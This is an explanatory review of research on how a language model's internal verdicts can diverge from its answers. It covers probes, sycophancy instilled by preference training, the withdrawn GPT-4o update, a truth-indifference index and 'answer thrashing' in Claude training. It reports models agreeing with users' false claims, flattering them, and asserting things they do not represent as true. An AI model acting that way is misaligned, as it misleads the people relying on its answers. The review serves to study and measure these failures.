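The study calculated K in three ways: from a probe's scores, from the model's word probabilities, and from the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. The probe gave the highest K in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best of the other two, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. This average lead ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

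Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every wrong answer below them.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 sampled answers. The figure fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the true answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in about 95% of such samples, so most of the true answers that never appeared probably had a probability below 0.3%.

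A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score would leave the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged. The gap looks more like what Villuri and colleagues call concealment. But Gekhman and colleagues found that asking the model to judge an answer always gave a higher K than measuring how likely the model was to produce it. Part of the missing information is therefore available in the output when someone else supplies the answer.

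Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue, when a person can't recall a word but would recognise it. They also mention Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. The tip-of-the-tongue comparison fits the difference between recognising and producing an answer, but people in that state usually notice that the word is missing, whereas Gemma would answer "BMW" most of the time.

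The experiment covers only four types of fact and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a single wrongly labelled answer can decide whether the probe's ranking counts as perfect. The probe might also have learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns high probability, because its correct training examples were the model's most probable answers and its incorrect ones were random draws at a high temperature. But that preference would have pushed the never-produced answers down the ranking, so it can't easily explain why they came first.

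### Whether probes create the gap

A probe that appears to find a model's hidden verdict may be picking up something visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues demonstrated this by asking models to write their own conclusions instead of judging given ones. Probes seemed to predict which conclusions were correct, but a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, did better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could have spotted many of the errors from the text alone.

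Poor labels can add to the problem. When the researchers counted a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true one, the label partly measured wording. Any probe that picked up wording would then seem to detect correctness, even on types of argument absent from its training data.

In the yes/no task, every answer is a single word, so its appearance can't help the probe, though the conclusion itself can. When the researchers removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded on its own. The premises mattered most when an invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles. For these conclusions, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, but the researchers had only 46 of them.

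In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found similar problems in widely used tests of whether researchers can detect false answers from internal states. Four of the six datasets put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the wording reached an AUC of 0.98 without using a model. They then tested 22 methods on answers that models had written freely. On one dataset, most methods did little better than chance, but two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91. On another, no method did reliably better than chance. Clues in the text therefore explain much of the reported success, but not all of it.

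A real internal signal may still track something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the name and the city so often occur together. They sorted wrong answers by how strongly they depended on such associations with the person or thing in the question. In a Llama model, existing methods detected the weakly associated errors well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 on the strongly associated ones, where the internal state looked much as it does when the model recalls a fact correctly. The researchers conclude that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. If so, a probe may label a familiar falsehood "true", and its agreement with the model's answer would be little evidence that the answer is correct.

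Experiments that alter the activations provide better evidence that a model uses the information a probe detects. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), shifting the activations along the direction a probe had identified changed the rate of false answers by about 9 percentage points, a modest effect. In the same study, probes did much better than output-based measures on questions that played on popular misconceptions, but only equally well on ordinary questions. Probes trained on one set of questions often did no better than chance on another.

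These doubts apply less to the evidence for the offset in Qwen3-0.6B, which comes from the model's word scores rather than a probe. Subtracting the score for NO from the score for YES gives margins that rank most of the conclusions correctly by validity, even though the model gives the same answer for all of them. Some of that ranking may reflect plausibility rather than logic.

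## Sycophancy as a consistent divergence produced by training

Qwen3-0.6B leaned toward YES before any preference training, so nobody had rewarded that lean. Sycophancy is the usual example of a lean that training does reward. A sycophantic model moves toward whatever the user seems to believe rather than toward one fixed answer, so its errors look scattered until one sorts the prompts by what the user said. For sycophancy to be a trained divergence, training must have rewarded agreeable answers, and the model's internal verdict must stay correct while it agrees with a mistaken user. The evidence that training sometimes rewards agreement is fairly good, but researchers disagree much more about whether the internal verdict stays correct.

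### How comparisons turn into a lean

A new assistant first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

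P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A slight preference among the people comparing answers can become a strong one in the assistant. Suppose they choose an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one in 55% of comparisons. The difference in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving far from its starting point, with strength β. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer against the correct one by exp(0.2/β). If β is 0.05, the odds grow about 55-fold, and the agreeable answer's share rises from 20% to about 93%. Real training may stop well short of this end point, and the scores also reflect other qualities,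 including accuracy. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how often people actually prefer agreeable answers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers, which Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

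"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually favoured the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they probably chose the sycophantic answers because they failed to notice the falsehood, rather than because they enjoyed agreement. The researchers had also picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so it was more persuasive than a typical one.

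Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the assistant gave in to suggested answers and repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often and increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked the text. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it. On this evidence, the reward partly strengthened the sycophancy and partly failed to correct it.

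Some of the finished assistants were very consistently sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a separate test, users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure, which cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust of the five assistants. All five are now several generations old, so these figures show the problem in its early form, not its present size.

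### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

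An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a correction scores 1 point higher than an agreeable answer on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings, the correction comes out 0.4 points ahead, and training makes it more probable. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable answer comes out 0.2 points ahead, and training favors it on every prompt of this kind.

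OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at this stage and gave more weight to the users' approval. That approval was poor evidence because user ratings were also part of the reward, and a test tends to miss an error if it relies on the same judgments that produced the error.

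OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of the user, so one can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already promised to adjust its training and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy.

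### Measurements from 2026

Agreement is often the right response, so a measure that counts every agreement will exaggerate sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only agreement with claims that needed correction or qualification. The language model used as the grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

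They used this grader to re-examine the explanation that people simply prefer agreement. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

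The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, with a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. How much a comparison rewards flattery thus depends on who judges and what the developers ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even well-founded agreement could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. They did not train a model on these datasets, so this is a conjecture.

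Developers sometimes replace human judges with a language model that scores answers by a written rubric. The researchers trained a model on automated judgments of this kind. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

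The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately with rubrics that emphasised each of 20 values and rubrics that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% when the rubrics emphasised a value and 36.93% when they suppressed it. This gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, and it was positive for all 20 values. This is good evidence that rewarding agreement causes more of it. But the effect was small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

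Information about the user had a larger effect, with no further training. In tests of 14 commercial and open models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy is far from universal in these models. The users were synthetic, so the figures can be used to compare models and conditions but not to estimate how often real users meet the problem.

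Training can also reduce deference. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says that some earlier Claude models agreed more with a government's official position when a question came in the local language than when it came in English. The difference was much smaller in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though slightly larger in Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes the reduction to targeted changes in training. This behavior resembles sycophancy because the language of a question is a cue about the user, but the tests measured only the slant of the answers, not whether the models were trying to please anyone.

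### Whether the verdict changes too

When a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, its answer diverges from what it represents only if it still represents Canberra as the capital. The measurements of answers described so far can't show whether the user's remark also changed that representation.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) tested seven open models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one condition, each question came after a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Three of the models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) appear to have had no instruction or preference training, so preference training can't be the only source of this behaviour. A model trained only to predict text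 may repeat an answer because it has just appeared in the prompt.

To find where the model began to favor the user's answer, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the activations of an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither answer scored clearly higher in the early layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer began to score higher when the prompt left out the user's opinion, and the user's answer did when the prompt included it. The predictions as a whole diverged sharply between the two conditions only in later layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's preference shifts first and its deeper representation follows.

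They describe this as learned knowledge being overridden, but their curves fit that description poorly. When the prompt contained the opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so the logit lens showed nothing for the opinion to override. However, the logit lens detects only information already in the form the readout uses, and a trained probe might have found a correct answer that the lens missed.

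The researchers also used activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run with those from another. When they inserted activations from a run without the user's opinion, Llama's agreement with the user fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. However, they patched layer 32, the last layer before the model computes word scores. Replacing the state there comes close to replacing the answer, so the experiment confirms that the last layer controls the output but provides little evidence about where the tendency to agree with the user begins.

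*Not Just RLHF* (2026) comes closer to testing the verdict. The researchers used ordinary four-option questions to train probes to identify the right option from a model's state, then applied the same probes to 400 questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. When a user asserted the wrong answer directly, the model gave in 44% of the time and the last-layer probe was right on 35.5% of questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When a simulated jury of other AI agents supported the wrong answer, the model gave in on 98% or more of questions in most of the strongest conditions, and the probe was right on about 1%. A probe that had only lost the signal would have scored about 25%, so its output had shifted toward wrong answers.

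If the probe reads which option the model represents as correct, these results mean that pressure changes the verdict, so most of the wrong answers are not divergences. But a probe on the last layer may instead read which option the model is about to choose. The two mostly coincide on ordinary questions, so training the probe on those questions can't separate them. The probe may also misread prompts unlike those it was trained on. Under direct assertion, the probe was wrong on 64.5% of questions while the model gave in on only 44%, so on at least 20.5% the probe was wrong although the model had not adopted the user's answer.

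Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reached the opposite conclusion. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, first by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15, whereas chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

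Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. He takes this to mean that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally helps the model resist agreeing. On his account, a model that agrees anyway has still registered the error.

The intervention gives good evidence that these heads affect whether Gemma-2-2B defers, but weaker evidence about the verdict in the cases where it did defer. The signal is a difference between averages over many prompts, so a model that usually resists could show a strong average even if the signal were missing whenever it deferred. Settling this would require examining the sycophantic answers separately. The unchanged accuracy is also less impressive in some models. Qwen3-8B scored 50% both before and after,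 which is what guessing would give on a true/false test with equal numbers of each.

Pandey's comparison of models before and after retraining is more direct evidence of what training changes. Meta gave its 70-billion-parameter Llama model new later-stage training between versions 3.1 and 3.3, and its sycophancy fell tenfold, but the shared heads remained. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, which reduced it by 93% in one and 46% in the other, and a probe for the error signal worked about as well as before. Training seems to have changed how much the signal affects the answer more than whether the signal exists. Rewards for agreement might do the reverse, making a model more sycophantic without making its verdicts worse, but these experiments only reduced sycophancy.

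Other studies suggest that these findings may conflict partly because models and situations differ. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions had a largely shared representation in Gemma-3-12B but more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), flattery and group pressure act on different parts of a model's internal state even when they lead to the same sycophantic behaviour. Results from an experiment with one kind of pressure may therefore not generalise.

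Models that reason in writing before they answer also vary. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares probes of a model's activations with classifiers that see only the written reasoning. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes did better by 15.2%, so the activations contained information about the coming agreement that the text did not show. In Falcon-H1R, the text classifiers did better by 8.7%. The paper calls the first pattern "deep" sycophancy and the second "surface" sycophancy, but a probe that predicts agreement well doesn't show that the model still has the right answer.

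*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains probes to recognise sycophantic answers, then steers the model by shifting its activations along the directions the probes found. If steering along a direction reduces agreement, that direction influences deference. The same limit applies here, because steering could work by letting the model state a correct answer it already represents or by making it less responsive to users in general.

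*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested several steering directions for making a model give in to a user. The most effective came entirely from a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The researchers had added a short statement of agreement or disagreement to the replies used to compute this direction, which may have helped. Still, the result suggests that preference training did not have to create a direction for giving in, since it could strengthen or weaken one that already existed.

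### An index of indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, approached the question by measuring how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. For each statement, let p be the probability that the model gives to its being true, and let y be 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

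index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. They calculate it as

r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of p and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

For example, suppose a speaker gives half of the statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so that σ is 0.4. If the speaker asserts the likely statements and denies the rest, r is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.4 × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If the speaker always says the opposite, r is −1 and the index is again 0. If the speaker decides by tossing a coin, r is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth rather than falsehood. A perfectly systematic liar gets the same index as an honest speaker, but r is negative for the liar and positive for the honest speaker.

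The index also can't distinguish a sycophant from someone who sometimes answers at random. Suppose a speaker repeats the user's opinion on 30% of the statements and reports their own belief on the rest. If the user's opinions are unrelated to the speaker's beliefs, r is about 0.7 and the index about 0.3. A speaker who tosses a coin on 30% of the statements gets the same score. Someone who knew the user's opinions could predict the sycophant's errors but not the coin-tosser's, so a high index can come from either systematic or random divergence.

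Liang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with versions trained to satisfy users immediately. The models played a shop assistant helping a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's private information listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, absent from it or unspecified.

| What Llama-3-8B knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
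|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can make what a model says diverge from what it would otherwise judge to be true.

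In this experiment, however, Liang and colleagues measured the model's "belief" by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and taking the probability of the first token of its reply, not by reading its activations. They were therefore comparing two kinds of output, a seemingly private judgment and a claim made to a customer. A model may answer these differently without having a verdict that a probe could find. The customer also always wanted the feature, so the training could have produced a general tendency to make positive claims, like the offset in Qwen3-0.6B, rather than a tendency to claim what each user wants to hear.

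### Deference as reasonable updating

People often have good reason to reconsider an answer when someone else gives a different one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that how far a model should change its answer in response to a user is "a nuanced question". If the user's opinion is evidence about the correct answer, a model that moves toward it may be responding to that evidence rather than trying to please the user.

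Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change. If the model favours A and the user says B,

new odds of B against A = old odds × P(user says B if B is right) / P(user says B if A is right).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60%, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. The user is right 70% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. If the user says the answer is B, the odds of B are multiplied by 7, which raises B to about 64% and lowers A to about 27%, so the model should switch to B. If the user is right only 40% of the time, the odds of B double, and the model should keep answering A.

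In experiments where the user is always wrong, a model that updates correctly on the user's answer can look sycophantic, because it has no evidence that the researchers chose a wrong answer on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't count agreement with valid claims as sycophancy, but their labels depend on whether the claim deserved agreement, not on how much evidence the model had. The labels can therefore count agreement with a mistaken user as sycophancy even when the model's evidence made agreement reasonable.

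Some of the updating account's predictions fail, though. A model that treats users' opinions as evidence should give more weight to a professor's than to a beginner's. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves at three levels of expertise, and this changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Llama's internal states for the three levels were also nearly identical. Rephrasing an expert's opinion made more difference. The models agreed 13.6% more often on average when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else. An expert's opinion is about equally good evidence either way, though a second-hand report may deserve slightly less trust.

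Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied how open users seemed to disagreement, which should have very little bearing on whether the users' claims are true. Averaged over the 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. This looks more like avoiding conflict than weighing evidence. Users who seem closed to disagreement may also sound more certain, and certainty can be weak evidence that a claim is true, but it would have to be strong evidence to justify a gap this large.

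These results count against updating as a full explanation, but models may still do some of it. The small models that Wang and colleagues tested may have been poor at using information about expertise, in which case they would treat professors and beginners alike even if they were updating. If a model really updates, its verdict and its answer should move together, leaving no divergence. One could test this by giving a model users with known records of accuracy and reading both its answer and its verdict. If the answer moved further than a user's record justified while the verdict stayed in line with the evidence, the user's testimony could not explain the difference.

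## Trained wrong answers that a model tries to correct

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw the model work out one answer, give another, and write that it hadn't meant to. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". A model that gives in to a mistaken user doesn't normally write such objections to its own answer. In the example in the model's system card, training had rewarded the wrong answer, but the model described it the way people describe a slip.

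### The triangle problem

The problem asked for the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model wrote 48. It checked the calculation, got 24 again, and went back to writing 48. It said "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later blamed a demon and its own possessed fingers. The solution it submitted correctly calculates S = 24 and then gives the area as 48.

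The 48 came from a wrong label in the training data, which made the reward for answering 48 higher than the reward for answering 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

Training on a wrong label could teach a model the wrong answer to a problem without spoiling its arithmetic. Suppose the correct answer is 24 but the problem is labeled 48. The model first answers 48 in 1% of attempts, and each round of training on the problem doubles the odds of that answer. After seven rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, so the model answers 48 in about 56% of attempts. Meanwhile, training on many other, correctly labeled problems keeps rewarding it for solving equations properly. The model could therefore acquire a strong tendency to answer 48 to this problem and still be able to work out 24.

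If the reward depended only on the final answer, it would also have discouraged the model from correcting itself. An attempt that disputed 48 but still gave it as the final answer would have received the same reward as one that answered 48 immediately, and a successful correction would have received less.

Opus 4.6 stated many times in the triangle transcript that the answer was 48, and each statement may also have made the next one more likely. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested models on worked solutions whose steps were correct but whose last sentence had been changed to state a wrong answer. One model gave that wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and the right one in 28%. Opus 4.6 produced its wrong answer itself, but a model processes its own earlier words in the same way as anyone else's.

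### Tracing the 48

To find out where the 48 came from, Anthropic broke the model's activations down into features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activation that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tendency to produce a certain word. A separate network learns these patterns by reconstructing the model's activations from as few patterns as it can. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the words whose scores it raises.

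An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular word. At a temperature of 1, a feature that adds 1.5 to the score for "48" and nothing to any other word's score multiplies the odds of "48" against any other word by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The graph also estimates which earlier features activated that one, so researchers can trace an influence back through the text. In the triangle transcript, the graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything.

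Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It produced explanations such as "the standard answer is 48" when given the activations at one token of the problem statement.

Together with the wrong label, these results make it likely that the model had memorised 48 as the answer to this problem. The oracle is weaker evidence than the graph, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that goes beyond what the activations contain. The graph is only an approximation, though, and Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24, which would directly test whether the feature caused the error.

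In the triangle case, the activations show the source of the wrong answer, and the evidence for the right one is in the model's written reasoning. This is the reverse of the Gemma result, where a probe ranked the right answer first and the output was wrong. A probe for the model's verdict on the triangle problem might well have returned 48 at the end of the problem statement and 24 after the calculation. The final answer of 48 would then match the first probe reading and diverge from the second. The second seems the better standard because it takes the model's reasoning into account, but nobody has published such a reading for this transcript.

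*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen3-32B reasoned to the right option on a multiple-choice question and then gave the wrong letter. The researchers measured the probability of each letter between the reasoning and the answer. The right letter was the most probable in about 84% of these cases, and its probability averaged 0.82 across all of them. The errors were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a particular wrong letter, and the researchers think late attention to that letter biased the answer.

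The 84% is harder to interpret because these cases are all failures by definition. If the program drew the letters at random, it would fail to pick a letter with a probability of 0.82 18% of the time, and a collection of failures would include every one of those draws. Chance is a poor explanation for the triangle case, though, because the model kept returning to the number that training had rewarded.

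### A feature for misspeaking

Anthropic found that another feature was active on many of the thrashing transcripts. It represents self-deprecating acknowledgements of errors, usually of misspeaking or mistyping. This could mean that the model represented 48 as an unintended answer. But the transcripts are full of remarks about writing the wrong number by accident, and the feature would probably be active on such remarks whatever caused them.

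Knowing when the feature became active would help to separate these explanations. If it became active at the "48", before any complaint, the model would have detected the error before writing about it. Anthropic reports that the feature was active on many of the transcripts, but not at which point. Even early activation would not show that the model had detected an internal conflict, because the text already contained the calculation that gave 24, and the model could have detected the contradiction from the text alone.

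### Frequency and later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimates the frequency of thrashing to be on the order of 0.01% of training transcripts. It also reports that thrashing was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate in Opus 4.6 was roughly 0.03%. The 0.5% figure in the Opus 4.6 card is for a panic and anxiety feature, not for thrashing. That feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress.

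Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer or completed its task. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. The triangle transcript, in which the model submitted the wrong number, therefore has an atypical ending, at least for the later model.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. It had attributed thrashing to wrong labels, but then found cases without them, including some involving variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises the findings, describes a model trying to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" that kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour, not just memorised answers.

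This broader explanation makes some thrashing look more like a slip of habit. The model may have learned the longer name from programs where it was correct, then used it where another name was needed, as Norman's driver follows the familiar road home. In that case, the divergence is not trained in the strict sense, because training did not reward the error itself. In the triangle problem, training did reward the answer that the model disowned.

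Anthropic found these cases because the transcripts contained objections to the wrong answer, so their low frequency does not measure how often wrong labels teach a model wrong answers. On other mislabelled problems, the model may have given the rewarded answer without comment, or adjusted its reasoning to reach it. If 1,000 wrong labels each taught the model a wrong answer and only 10 of the transcripts contained objections, those 10 would show training overriding correct reasoning, but they would not reliably indicate what happened in the other 990. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed for this comparison.

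Later system cards report related behaviour that is easy to confuse with thrashing. In a transcript from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model repeatedly makes a final decision about which internet addresses some code should accept, then reconsiders. It swears in frustration, as people do when they keep making the same slip, but it can't settle on a decision, and nothing suggests that it decided on one option and wrote another. Both this kind of sustained uncertainty and the outbursts of frustration became less common by the end of training.

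Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.8 to have bursts of frustration during training, but did not show unusual uncertainty. Anthropic says it is still unsure of the root cause. Some of these bursts may involve thrashing, but counting them doesn't show how often thrashing occurs, because a model can also express frustration when a task is too hard.

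### Putting a word in a model's mouth

In the triangle transcript, the model could have noticed its error just by reading what it had written. To find out whether a model uses anything besides the text, researchers have to keep the text the same and change the activations. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

In one trial, the model read a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly and had to reply with a word that came to mind. The experimenter filled in an unrelated word, "bread", as if the model had said it. When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said it was an accident. A person reading the same exchange would probably have guessed the same.

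Lindsey then repeated the question after changing the model's activations. He computed an activation pattern for bread by comparing the activations for that word with those for other words. He added this pattern to the activations at points before the reply, as if the model had already been thinking about bread. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect.

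The visible text was identical in both conditions, so the model's judgment must also have depended on its earlier activations. This is the best evidence that a model's claim to have misspoken can depend on its internal state. However, the process could be as simple as checking whether those activations made the word likely, which doesn't require anything like a memory of having chosen it.

The experiment also shows that the model's judgment can be wrong. The experimenter chose "bread" in both conditions, so the model made a mistake when it went from correctly disowning the word to accepting it as its own. Anyone who can alter a model's activations can apparently make it accept a word it didn't produce.

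A separate experiment in the same study suggests that the ability is limited. Lindsey inserted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no insertion, it never claimed to have noticed one. A positive report was therefore good evidence of an insertion, but the lack of a report was little evidence that nothing had been inserted, because the model missed most insertions. These rates are for noticing an inserted concept and can't be assumed to hold for disowning a word. Inserting a concept is also artificial, and a model might detect its ordinary errors more or less often.

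Lindsey's result seems at first to conflict with the triangle. The model accepted "bread" as its own but not 48, even though the "say 48" feature was active before it answered. This may be because it had calculated 24 in the meantime, which made 24 the expected answer. A tendency to produce "48" may also affect the judgment differently from the concept of the number, or the contradiction in the text may have been too obvious to miss. Researchers could test the last explanation by removing the calculation from the text and asking the model whether it had meant to write 48.

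### How far to trust "I didn't mean to write that"

The model's choice of words is not good evidence of what happened inside it. It has no fingers, so it must have taken the idea that they were possessed from human writing, where complaints about typing the wrong thing are common. An exasperated remark about a typing error is a natural continuation after a correct calculation followed several times by a wrong number. A model could write such a remark with no internal sign of an error.

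The remark can still be true. In the triangle transcript, the model wrote that something other than its calculation was producing the 48. The attribution graph and the wrong label both agree with this, and neither depends on what the model wrote. "By accident" is less accurate, since training had made the answer likely. The model had no obvious way to detect that, just as a person who keeps making the same slip may not know which habit causes it.

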